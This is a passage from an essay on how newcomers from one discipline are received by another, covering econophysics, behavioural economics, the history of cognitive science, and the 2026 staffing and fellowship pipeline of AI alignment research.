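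Defenders had two main replies. Kenneth Shepsle argued that researchers should keep a flawed theory until they have a better one. Bernard Grofman had already suggested judging the theory by changes in turnout, such as whether fewer people vote when it becomes less convenient. Turnout does fall then, but any theory in which people dislike inconvenience predicts that. Green and Shapiro's criticism is therefore strong on turnout, but it is weaker on legislatures, where a few professionals bargain for high stakes and have good reason to calculate.

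Rational choice kept its place in political science, but resentment of it persisted. In October 2000 an anonymous email signed "Mr. Perestroika" accused the discipline's leading journal of favouring statistics and game theory, and hundreds of political scientists supported the protest.

### Economists' status and reading habits

Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, counted how often the leading American journals in three fields cited the top 25 journals in each of the others between 2000 and 2009:

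| Citing journal | References to economics | References to political science | References to sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

The sociology journal cited Becker 41 times, while the economics journal cited Pierre Bourdieu, the most cited name in American sociology, once. The count leaves out books, which matter more in sociology and political science, and sociologists may often cite economists to disagree with them. Neither seems likely to explain so large a difference.

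Fourcade and her colleagues attribute much of it to status. Economists earn more than other social scientists, advise governments, and agree unusually widely on what good research looks like. Fourcade and her colleagues use a 2006 survey in which 57% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from one discipline, compared with 25% of sociologists and 9% of psychologists. These percentages are rough, because the survey sampled only 100 people in each field and fewer than half of the economists replied. According to Bruegel's *The superiority of economists*, the economist Paul Krugman agreed that a steep hierarchy tends to make successful economists intellectually arrogant.

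Fourcade and her colleagues write that economists often look to people in other fields like colonists, who may ask the locals for guidance but rarely learn much from them. So a group can change a field it has entered without reading much of its literature, but this creates lasting hostility. Few other migrants have had economists' pay or political influence to help them.

### Psychologists who tested economists' assumptions

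The psychologists Lazear discussed under the heading "Barbarians At the Gate" had learned economic theory before they criticised it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people contradict themselves about bets. Many people choose a near-certain $4 over about a 30% chance of $16, yet many of them set a higher minimum price for selling the second bet. Someone who would take no less than $5 for the risky bet and no less than $3.80 for the safe one should value the risky bet more, but these people chose the safe one.

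Economic theory assumes that people have consistent preferences, so economists had to respond. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiments with real money and extra controls, hoping to show that the result did not matter for economics. The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott reported this in the *American Economic Review* in 1979.

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal. The theory kept the standard assumption that a person weighs the possible outcomes and picks the best option, but changed how those outcomes are valued. People judge gains and losses relative to their current position, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Economists could test the new formula and the old one on the same choices.

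Lazear was unconvinced by psychologists who only pointed out puzzles. Kahneman and David Schkade had found that Californians were no happier than other Americans, although people expect life there to be pleasant. Lazear replied that no economist would be surprised, because if California made everyone happier, people would move there until higher land prices cancelled the advantage. His objection was reasonable, and it shows that the two sides were arguing about the same data.

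Acceptance still took decades. Kahneman shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. Richard Thaler, an economist who had worked with him and publicised such puzzles to other economists, won it in 2017. By then economists did much of the work in behavioural economics, so psychologists' influence on the field was greater than their presence in it.

### Why physicists looked for power laws

Econophysicists apply the methods of statistical physics to markets and other economic subjects. The name dates from the mid-1990s and comes from H. Eugene Stanley, a physicist at Boston University. Much of the early work concerned power laws, in which the chance of a value larger than *x* is:

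P(X > x) = Cx^(−α)

Here *C* is a constant and the exponent α determines how quickly large values become rare. If α is 3, doubling *x* makes the event 2³ = 8 times as rare. The bell curve behaves very differently. Suppose a share moves by more than 2% on one trading day in 22. The table extends this figure with a power law and with a bell curve:

| Daily move larger than | Power law with α = 3 | Bell curve |
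|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 day in 22 | 1 day in 22 |
| 4% | 1 day in 176 | 1 day in about 16,000 |
| 8% | 1 day in 1,408 | 1 day in about 800 trillion |

The power law gives an 8% move every five or six years, which is much closer to what happens in real markets.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review by the physicist Mark Newman, covers reported power laws for the populations of cities, earthquakes, lunar craters, solar flares and many other cases. Physicists had a particular reason to find them exciting, because the properties of a magnet about to lose its magnetism also follow power laws, and very different materials share the same exponents. Physicists call this universality. If markets had universal exponents too, a theorist could ignore most details of the people trading in them, as Hopfield had hoped to ignore most details of neurons.

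Some econophysicists expected to replace economics rather than add to it. *Econophysics* (2011), a review of the field, says that physicists have learned to distrust their own models, while economists' ideas have "solidified into dogmas".

### Criticism from sympathetic economists

In 2006 four economists who had welcomed econophysics, including Gallegati and Keen, published a warning titled *Worrying trends in econophysics*. They praised its contributions to finance and industrial economics, where data are plentiful, but complained that econophysicists did not know earlier work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal laws everywhere, and borrowed unsuitable models from physics.

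The fourth complaint concerned models of money that treat people like molecules in a gas. Two people with $30 and $10 meet, pool their $40 and split it at random. After many such meetings in a large population, the share of people with more than *x* dollars settles at e^(−*x*/*T*), where *T* is the average. If the average is $20, about 14% have more than $40 and 0.7% have more than $100. The calculation works because the total amount of money stays constant, like the total energy of an isolated gas. But income in an industrial economy comes from production, and a model that includes only exchange can't explain how people earn it.

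McCauley (2006), in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, replied for the physicists and conceded a good deal. He agreed that money is not conserved, since banks create it through credit, but said that most leading groups had never assumed otherwise. He also agreed that there was no reason to expect universal exponents. The exponents he cited for financial markets correspond to α values from about 1 to 6, which means that a price move twice as large is about 2 to 64 times as rare.

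He did not concede that econophysicists should read economics. He wrote that it was "safer to ignore the lessons taught in standard economics texts" because nobody had shown that the models in them fit real markets. He also proposed that economics students drop some microeconomics and macroeconomics to make time for statistical physics and cell biology.

McCauley may be right about the textbooks, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because economists had also studied the data. Benoit Mandelbrot described the heavy tails of cotton prices in a business journal in 1963, and the economist Eugene Fama took up his idea the same year. A physicist who skipped the textbooks still needed to know about that work. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) goes further on statistics. It quotes the four economists at length and then answers, adapting a remark attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that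 anyone who needs statistics to prove a theory should have thought of a better one.

### A proper test for a power law

Taking logarithms of both sides of a power law gives log P = log C − α log x, which is a straight line. Many researchers therefore plotted their data on logarithmic scales and, when the plot looked fairly straight, concluded that the data followed a power law. But other distributions also look straight over a limited range, including the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

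Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter procedure:

1. Estimate the exponent, and the value above which the power law is supposed to hold, with standard statistical methods instead of a ruler.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law. If fewer than one in ten fit it as badly as the real data do, reject the power law.
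3. If it survives, check whether another distribution, such as the lognormal, fits as well or better.

They applied this to 24 data sets for which other researchers had proposed power laws. Seven failed the second step, including the fortunes of the richest Americans. The other 17 were compatible with a power law, but usually with some other distribution as well. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*, gave really convincing support.

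The result undermines arguments that start from an exact power law and infer that markets behave like magnets. It doesn't show that extreme events are rarer than econophysicists claimed, because many of the alternatives also have heavy tails. Econophysicists can't easily dismiss the result as hostility from economists, because Newman is a physicist and Cosma Shalizi trained as one.

### Physics journals and banks

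Econophysicists could disregard economists' objections because they had other readers. Gingras and Schinckus's *The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics* (2012) traces the field's core authors and its links with other disciplines. As the title suggests, econophysics developed under the protection of physics. Its main outlet was *Physica A*, a physics journal, where about a fifth of the articles in 2007 used the word "econophysics". Authors there had to satisfy editors and referees from physics, and their papers counted towards careers in physics departments.

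Econophysicists could also find approval at banks. The physicist Imre Kondor helped organise a conference on econophysics in 1997 and then joined a bank. In Physics Today's *The controversial subject of econophysics* (2009), he says he "never met any animosity at all" there, while many academic economists regarded econophysicists as dilettantes.

In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, Ormerod (2016), one of the four original critics, found that econophysicists still neglected economics and statistics. He still thought they had made important contributions, but said they lacked influence with both economists and policy makers. *Econophysics* (2019) is subtitled "Still fringe after 30 years?"

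### The Santa Fe Institute

In 1987 the Santa Fe Institute, home of the summer school on complex systems, brought together about twenty people, roughly half of them economists. The physicist Philip Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow, both Nobel laureates, led the two sides. If a distinguished ally in the host field, such as Arrow, were enough, this migration into economics should have succeeded.

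Brian Arthur, an economist who ran the institute's first economics programme, later devised a puzzle about a Santa Fe bar called El Farol. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. People therefore have to try different rules of thumb and drop those that fail. Arthur and his colleagues also simulated a stock market whose traders learned in this way. Prices stayed near the value that standard theory predicts when the traders revised their rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appeared when they revised them quickly.

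Physicists simplified the bar problem into the Minority Game, in which players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. They analysed it thoroughly with the mathematics of disordered magnets, but most of the results appeared in physics journals and few economists used them. Economists also disputed how new some of the institute's ideas were. Krugman complained that popular accounts credited Arthur with introducing increasing returns, the tendency of some products or firms to gain an advantage as they grow, when he and other economists had been using the idea for years.

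Economists did take up some of this work, usually after a fellow economist had connected it to an economic question. Xavier Gabaix, an economist who had published with Stanley's group, asked why economies have booms and slumps. If a million equal firms each fluctuated independently by 10%, their ups and downs would nearly cancel, and total output would fluctuate by only 10%/√1,000,000, or 0.01%. But firm sizes roughly follow a power law, so a few firms are large enough to affect total output on their own. In 2011 Gabaix reported in *Econometrica* that fluctuations specific to the 100 largest American firms could explain about a third of the variation in the country's growth. Some official bodies have also used simulations of interacting agents, including the Bank of England, which published one of the British housing market in 2016.

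### Why host fields reject newcomers

Host fields sometimes reject newcomers' work for good reason, but wrong results can't be the whole explanation. Econophysicists' gas-like models of income left out production, and McCauley himself gave up on universal exponents. Yet econophysicists were right that markets have heavy tails, and this brought them little influence. Political scientists, meanwhile, adopted rational choice theory despite its trouble explaining voter turnout.

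Ignorance of earlier work would explain well why economists were less receptive to physicists than to psychologists. Kahneman and Tversky knew which assumption they were attacking and published where its defenders would read them. Physicists often presented ideas as new that economists had debated since the 1960s. *Breaking down the barriers between econophysics and financial economics* (Jovanovic and Schinckus, 2016) adds that the two groups lack a common scientific culture, so even a well-read physicist might have struggled to persuade economists. The exception to this pattern is economists themselves, who influenced sociology even though they hardly cite it.

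Threatened status most plausibly explains rejection where specialists stood to lose something. Finance professors lost their field, political scientists saw formal work fill their main journal, and biochemists saw molecular biologists take the credit for studying the chemistry of life. The explanation is harder to show for econophysics, because few physicists competed for economists' jobs. Economists did accept power laws from Gabaix, a fellow economist. That may be because he wasn't a physicist, which would fit the status explanation, or because he also explained what the power laws meant for the economy.

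Independence from economics best explains why the physicists' faults lasted. Physicists could publish in *Physica A* without learning the economics literature, whereas those who needed an economics department's approval would have had to learn it or leave. Rejection may also have caused some of this independence, since some physicists may have kept to physics journals because economics journals turned them down. Even so, ignorance and independence together explain more of the econophysicists' isolation than economists' pride does.

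### Warning signs

A recruiter can observe most of these within a newcomer's first year or two:

- The newcomer can't explain why intelligent specialists believe what they do. Disagreeing with them is fine, but someone who calls the whole literature worthless has probably not read enough of it.
- The newcomer brings the same technique to every problem and can't name a result that would make them drop it.
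- Referees, hiring committees and funders all come from the origin field, so nobody who knows the host field can insist on corrections.
- Only other newcomers cite or use the work. A busy conference and a growing list of papers can hide this for years.

Specialists' criticism also helps a recruiter judge a newcomer's work. If specialists can point to a missing reference or a false assumption, the newcomer can fix it. If they only call the newcomer a dilettante, the recruiter should ask for an example, and should worry less about the work if nobody can give one. Paying two specialists to criticise an early draft is a cheap way to find out whether they have specific objections, and the recruiter can see from the next draft whether the newcomer listened.

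## Holding a field of many disciplines together, as cognitive science tried to

Most economists never asked for the physicists' help and ignored it. Cognitive science, the study of the mind as an information processor, began with more goodwill between disciplines. In the 1950s, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists found they needed one another, and philosophers, neuroscientists and anthropologists later joined them. They founded a journal and a society that still exist. But most of them stayed in their own disciplines, and psychologists came to dominate the journal.

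### Why psychologists went looking for allies

When George Miller studied psychology at Harvard in the early 1940s, most American experimental psychologists were behaviourists. They held that a scientific psychology should study only behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's mental events. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, recalls learning to translate his ideas into behaviourist jargon, in which memory became "learning" and perception became "discrimination". A scientist's reputation could depend on doing this well. In 1951 he still professed a behaviourist bias, but by 1956 he had stopped pretending to be a behaviourist.

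The word "revolution" exaggerates what happened. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?*, a historian's account, says that behaviourist research on learning prospered throughout the 1950s, partly because psychology had split into subfields that could develop side by side. Behaviourism also had little influence outside the United States. *The cognitive revolution in Europe* objects that Miller distorts psychology's role by suggesting that behaviourism kept psychology out of the movement, though Miller did acknowledge Jean Piaget's work on children's thinking in Geneva and Frederic Bartlett's on memory in Cambridge. So the revolt against behaviourism mainly explains why American experimentalists needed new ideas, many of which they found in engineering.

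### Bits, chunks and the meeting of 1956

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proposed a way to measure information. A message chosen from *N* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *N* bits, so one chosen from eight carries three bits. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10.

Miller used this to study short-term memory. Most people can repeat about seven random digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they could repeat only two words from the list, but they can repeat about five. Miller concluded that memory holds a limited number of familiar units, which he called chunks. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* gives the example of 149217761860, which is too long for most people to remember until they read it as the dates 1492, 1776 and 1860. What counts as a chunk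 depends on what a person already knows, which Shannon's theory didn't cover and strict behaviourists wouldn't discuss.

Miller presented this work at MIT on 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a computer program that proved theorems in logic. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that Shannon's model of language, which chooses each word according to the few before it, could never produce all the sentences of English. He proposed grammatical rules instead, such as one that replaces "sentence" with "noun phrase + verb phrase" and others that break those phrases down further. Newell and Simon's program also applied rules to symbols, and this similarity suggested a common way to describe thinking.

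Miller left with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that experimental psychology, linguistics and computer simulation belonged to a larger whole. He dates the conception of cognitive science to that day. But the participants did not necessarily start working together. Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard in 1960 with a Carnegie Corporation grant. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer as saying that computers played very little part in the center's work.

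### Sloan's programme and its hexagon

In 1976 the Sloan Foundation, which later paid for the computational neuroscience centres, had just finished a programme in neuroscience and wanted to connect the study of the brain with that of the mind. A year later Miller heard that its staff were considering spending the money on artificial intelligence (AI). He told them, "shamelessly" as he puts it, that they would end up buying computers, and that AI was only part of a movement involving at least six disciplines. The foundation was receptive, partly because critics said it had become an extension of MIT's endowment. The usual list of six disciplines therefore began partly as an argument for spreading a grant programme more widely. Miller himself thought only psychology, linguistics and computer science were central.

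Sloan then asked a committee in 1978 to report on the state of the field. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Its members knew their own disciplines and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, they were unwilling to judge one another's disciplines, so each member summarized their own, and Miller and two other editors patched the summaries together.

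The report's only diagram, which became famous, shows the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with a line between two of them wherever researchers were already using the tools of both. Lines connect 11 of the 15 possible pairs. The line between linguistics and computer science, for example, represents computational linguistics. The diagram made the field look more connected than the committee had found it to be, because a line could represent a few dozen specialists whose work most of their colleagues never read.

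Sloan gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. The University of California, San Diego used some of its grant for a conference in 1979, which became the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Two psychologists, Donald Norman and Allan Collins, and an AI researcher, Roger Schank, founded the society that year. They had started the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 with another AI researcher, Eugene Charniak.

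Seminars and symposia flourished for several years, until Sloan moved on. The clearest result probably came from one of the smaller grants, which Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school used to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought. In 1989 two other foundations put up $12 million to establish that field as a discipline, according to Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. The recipients included Oxford, MIT and a group of institutions in La Jolla, as the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* reports.

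### What happened to cognitive science?

Rafael Núñez, who taught in San Diego's cognitive science department, and five colleagues asked this question in the title of a 2019 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They distinguished a multidisciplinary field, in which disciplines cooperate but stay separate, from an interdisciplinary one, in which they merge into a coherent whole. In their view cognitive science started as the first and should have become the second. They used four indicators to check whether it had:

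| Indicator | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology far ahead, anthropology practically absent |
| Citations | Journals linked to *Cognitive Science* by citations in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Strong ties to psychology, almost none to anthropology |
| Doctoral training | The fields in which cognitive science faculty took their doctorates | Psychology prominent, no anthropologists, and a different mix in each department |
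| Curricula | Courses that cognitive science programmes require | No consistent core, and no compulsory course in anthropology |

Núñez and his colleagues concluded that the field had not become coherent, and called it "a textbook case of failed interdisciplinarity".

Other counts agree about psychology. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, reports that psychologists' share of the authors in *Cognitive Science* rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She looked at only two issues per decade, so these figures are rough. She also cites data that Richard Cooper collected on the fields authors listed when they submitted papers to the journal:

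| Field | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

The columns add up to more than 100%, presumably because authors could list several fields. Philosophy and anthropology started low and fell further.

### The case for staying plural

Another of the society's journals, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published 11 commentaries on the article. Hardly any commentators disputed that psychology dominated or that the field had no single theory, but they disagreed about whether this was a failure.

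Gentner, a psychologist, compares cognitive science to speakers of six different languages who meet to solve a common problem. Each can learn one or two of the other languages, so they don't need to invent a seventh. She expects most of the productive work to involve two disciplines at a time, as it did in cognitive neuroscience. A fixed theory would also have excluded later ideas, such as the view that having a body shapes how people think.

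She adds that the founders never wanted a single theory. She sent Norman and Collins the article, which called their field a failure, and asked them. Norman replied that he had "most definitely" not expected one coherent view of cognition, and Collins that he hadn't thought about it. Both had read the article before answering, and they were recalling their intentions from forty years earlier. The founders evidently didn't all want the same thing, since Miller, who edited the Sloan report, wrote in 2003 of "the original dream of a unified science" and said he still found it hard to resist.

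Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects to how Núñez and his colleagues analysed citations. Their method, hierarchical clustering, puts each journal on one branch of a tree, which doesn't suit a journal that draws on several disciplines. Suppose a cognitive science journal has a similarity of 0.6 to a psychology journal and 0.5 to a linguistics journal, and those two have a similarity of only 0.1 to each other. The method first joins the closest pair, cognitive science and psychology. It may then treat them as a group whose similarity to linguistics is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3. On the finished tree, the cognitive science journal looks like a branch of psychology, and its strong link to linguistics doesn't show. Schunn also notes that, even in these trees, the core cognitive science journals grew closer to one another and further from traditional cognitive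 psychology journals between 2000 and 2014.

Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, makes a similar point about anthropology, whose researchers often publish in books. An article she describes, on how people in Madagascar understand death, cites 51 sources. More than half are anthropological, but only two appeared in anthropology journals, so a count of citations between journals would miss nearly all of that influence. In *Topics in Cognitive Science*, she found anthropological subjects or methods in 55 of 442 contributions, about 12%. However, that journal's editors actively recruit work from outside the mainstream, and one of its special topics was the role of anthropology itself. Her count shows that anthropologists will contribute when invited, but not that they are part of the field's ordinary work.

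The criticism of curricula is harder to answer. Schunn argues that no department can cover six disciplines well, so it makes sense for each to specialise. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute is strong in psychology, Johns Hopkins in linguistics and the Central European University in neuroscience. If they all relied on neuroscience, a cut in its funding would hurt them all. That is a good reason for departments to differ, but a student may still reasonably ask what every cognitive science graduate is sure to know. In the early 1990s, the National Science Foundation was already planning a workshop on making the undergraduate major more coherent.

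Some other replies are more general. Goldstone argues in *Becoming cognitive science* (2019) that the nature and origin of minds is a coherent enough subject for a field. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues maintain in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'* (2019) that the criteria don't reflect the field, which they say is thriving. Núñez and his colleagues answered in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* that their critics had blurred the difference between cooperating and merging. They are right that the disciplines didn't merge, but they haven't shown that merging would have produced better science. Showing that would require comparing the discoveries of merged fields with those of looser ones, and none of the four indicators measures discoveries.

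### Three explanations

The shared theory broke down. For about twenty years, many linguists, psychologists and AI researchers described thinking as the application of rules to symbols. In the early 1980s, connectionists began to model it with artificial neural networks instead. The two sides argued for years over how children learn the past tense. David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a single network to produce both regular and irregular forms. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that children who say "falled" must have learned a rule, and memorise irregular forms such as "fell" separately.

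This quarrel doesn't seem to have broken up the field, which was poorly integrated beforehand. In 1978, when the symbolic theory was at its strongest, members of the Sloan committee couldn't discuss one another's work. The theory had already proved less useful across disciplines than the 1956 meeting suggested. In 1962 Miller found that sentences were harder to understand and remember when Chomsky's grammar needed more steps to derive them, but later experiments gave mixed results. Abrahamsen and Bechtel explain that Chomsky was describing what speakers know about their language, and didn't consider it a linguist's job to explain how they produce or understand a particular sentence. When Terry Winograd wrote a program in the early 1970s that followed commands in English, he found Chomsky's grammar unsuitable and adapted another.

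A discipline also doesn't need an agreed theory to hold together. Schunn observes that psychologists still disagree about whether people forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere, a question they have studied since the nineteenth century. Psychology has survived despite this disagreement because it has its own departments and degrees.

**Older departments controlled academic posts.** According to *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?*, the creators of cognitive science did not at first try to found a new discipline, and each group kept its original affiliation. A young linguist who spent years learning to program would usually still have needed other linguists' approval for a permanent post. Sloan's grants paid for contact between disciplines and made many scholars more familiar with one another's work, but they could easily stop talking to one another when the money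 ended. Sloan's later neuroscience fellowships paid salaries instead, and many of the fellows stayed.

This explains why few people made cognitive science their main career, but not why cognitive science departments that could choose their own staff hired no anthropologists, or why they never agreed on a curriculum.

**Psychology took over cognitive science later**, so its dominance can't explain the original lack of integration. The first volume of *Cognitive Science* had eight articles by computer scientists, six by psychologists and one by authors from both fields. Psychology took over partly because it had more people. Bender notes that the American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association 10,000. If members of each were equally likely to submit a paper, psychologists would submit about twelve times as many as anthropologists.

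The journal's standards made the imbalance worse. Gentner asks reviewers to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on people, since a good computer simulation or an analysis of recorded language can be a contribution on its own. The linguist Matthew Goldrick thinks psychology's dominance comes from too narrow a view of what counts as evidence about the mind. If he is right, inviting more disciplines won't help much while reviewers judge their papers by psychologists' rules.

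Between Cooper's two periods, the share of submissions from computer scientists fell by more than half, but psychology's share also fell, so psychologists didn't simply crowd out everyone else. Gentner points out that many AI researchers had moved to companies, where their projects didn't require them to think about human cognition.

Control of posts therefore best explains why the disciplines never merged. The journal's later imbalance had more to do with psychology's size, its reviewers' habits and the departure of AI researchers. The breakdown of the shared theory mattered least. The argument over neural networks brought some disciplines closer together. At a small conference in San Diego in June 1979, neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and engineers found they were working on similar models.

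### Whether language models are bringing the disciplines back together

Language models have given psychologists, linguists and computer scientists something to study in common. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by training an existing language model further on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, usually better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

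Critics doubted that this explained anything about people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could recall as many as 256 digits. A model of human memory ought to fail after about seven, as Miller's subjects did. Evidently a model can predict people's choices in familiar experiments without having the limits that shape human thinking. The psychologists and computer scientists in this dispute at least read one another's work and test the same model.

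Linguists disagree about how much language models can teach them. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald's 2025 paper, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, argues that the models can help answer basic questions about how people learn and process language, without making linguistic theory unnecessary. Many of Chomsky's followers reply that a system trained on far more language than any child hears can reveal little about how children learn.

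Cooper's figures end in 2019, so they can't show whether computer scientists have returned to cognitive science. One sign would be a rise in their share of the journal's submissions from 11.6%. But much of the joint work on language models appears at computing conferences, so a count of one journal's authors would not include it.

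## Checking which conditions hold in alignment today

Researchers in several disciplines were willing to join cognitive science, but the field had few posts of its own. Alignment in late 2026 is instead short of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Thousands of people apply to enter the field, and short programmes train many of them. OpenAI also hopes to automate AI research before scientists could finish a slow retraining.

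### How many people work on alignment

The most detailed public tally, from September 2025, put about 620 full-time researchers at organisations working on technical AI safety, and about 490 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment, since it includes work such as protecting AI systems from attack. Sorting the tally's entries by employer gives roughly this picture:

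| Employer | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and small companies | 350 | 56% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Large AI companies | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |

These numbers are rough. The analyst estimated many of them from organisations' websites and apparently listed one organisation twice. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that it had about 18 technical researchers, not ten. The numbers also leave out academics who work on alignment without calling it AI safety.

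The figures for AI companies are the least certain. The tally includes a total of 85 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Olson (2026) made a separate estimate of safety staff in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. Her count may include people who work on preventing misuse rather than on alignment. Replacing the tally's 85 with her figure would raise the technical total to about 900, so a reasonable estimate for alignment is between 600 and 1,000 people, plus an unknown number of academics.

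Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown of alignment researchers' original disciplines. Most of the groups in the tally experiment on language models or study the inner workings of neural networks, so computer science is probably the most common background. Only ten of the 620 researchers worked at organisations that the analyst classed as interdisciplinary. But scientists from other fields already work at other organisations. For example, Ryan Kidd, who runs the research fellowship MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), has a doctorate in physics.

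### Many applicants, few lasting posts

In 2025, the American government gave scientists a reason to look for work elsewhere by cancelling research grants and proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress did not accept a cut that large. It is unclear how many of the affected scientists considered alignment, and some would rather move abroad than change fields.

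Many people want to enter the field. About 2,200 applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 programme, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. Another organisation received 670 applications for one job. In interviews published in 2026, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most of the thirteen came from areas such as technology, policy and law, so their difficulties are weak evidence of how many research scientists are ready to move.

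Short-term fellowships pay well by academic standards. MATS offers its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, with housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, apparently an unofficial copy of Anthropic's terms, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, for four months. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) has also advertised longer, two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto.

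The shortage comes after the fellowships, when graduates look for jobs. An April 2026 overview of hiring projected that AI safety fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the whole field's headcount in the tally from a few months earlier. Employers say they lack senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, so they choose the few juniors who can already work alone. A neuroscientist or economist who needs a year to become useful is a poor fit for such a job, even if they would eventually be the better researcher.

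### What the programmes for newcomers have achieved

MATS reports that 446 fellows took part in its first four years, that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded an organisation. It welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, but these figures cover all its fellows, many of whom were not outsiders. *MATS fellow selection* warns that the alumni survey is voluntary and attracts the more successful alumni.

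*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the problem of voluntary replies by looking up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. It also finds that about 80% are still in AI safety, although its author calls the result preliminary. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which counts as staying in the field but may mean they could not find a job.

Neither figure shows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and the phage course's count has the same limitation. MATS is large enough to find out by comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. It put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026 and now plans three cohorts a year, so within a year it could have nearly 200 people in each group. The comparison would have to account for different mentors ranking different applicants and for some people on the waiting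 list later getting in.

PIBBSS, the fellowship run by Principles of Intelligence, is closer to a programme that recruits outsiders. It takes researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory, and pairs each with an alignment mentor for three months. It is aimed at people who have a doctorate or are working towards one. PIBBSS says that more than 73 alumni have gone on to roles in government, AI companies, universities and independent research, and some alumni founded the research organisation Simplex. In its review of the 2024 programme, PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated their fellows' results at seven out of ten or higher. It also reported a need for more technical help with experiments and more support after the fellowship.

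The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project announced its 60 grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge them. The grants let mathematicians and economists work on alignment while keeping their existing posts. A published paper won't show whether its author has changed fields, so the better sign will be whether grantees keep working on alignment after their grants run out.

### First problems, common terms and access to models

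A newcomer to alignment can find a first problem quickly. Experiments on a small language model can be nearly as cheap and fast as Delbrück's experiments on phage, and MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers. It is harder to tell whether a problem is the right one to work on. Protein researchers could compare a prediction with a measured structure, but when an AI system works on problems beyond its examiners' knowledge, there may be no trusted answer to compare its work with.

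Researchers who run experiments share the vocabulary of machine learning and often study the same models. Theorists have less in common. Many work independently and invent their own terms, so two people can develop much the same idea without recognising it in each other's writing. They also lack a shared notation like the quantum circuit, which let computer scientists and physicists work from the same diagram. Some people in the field think "alignment" has become a label for several different aims.

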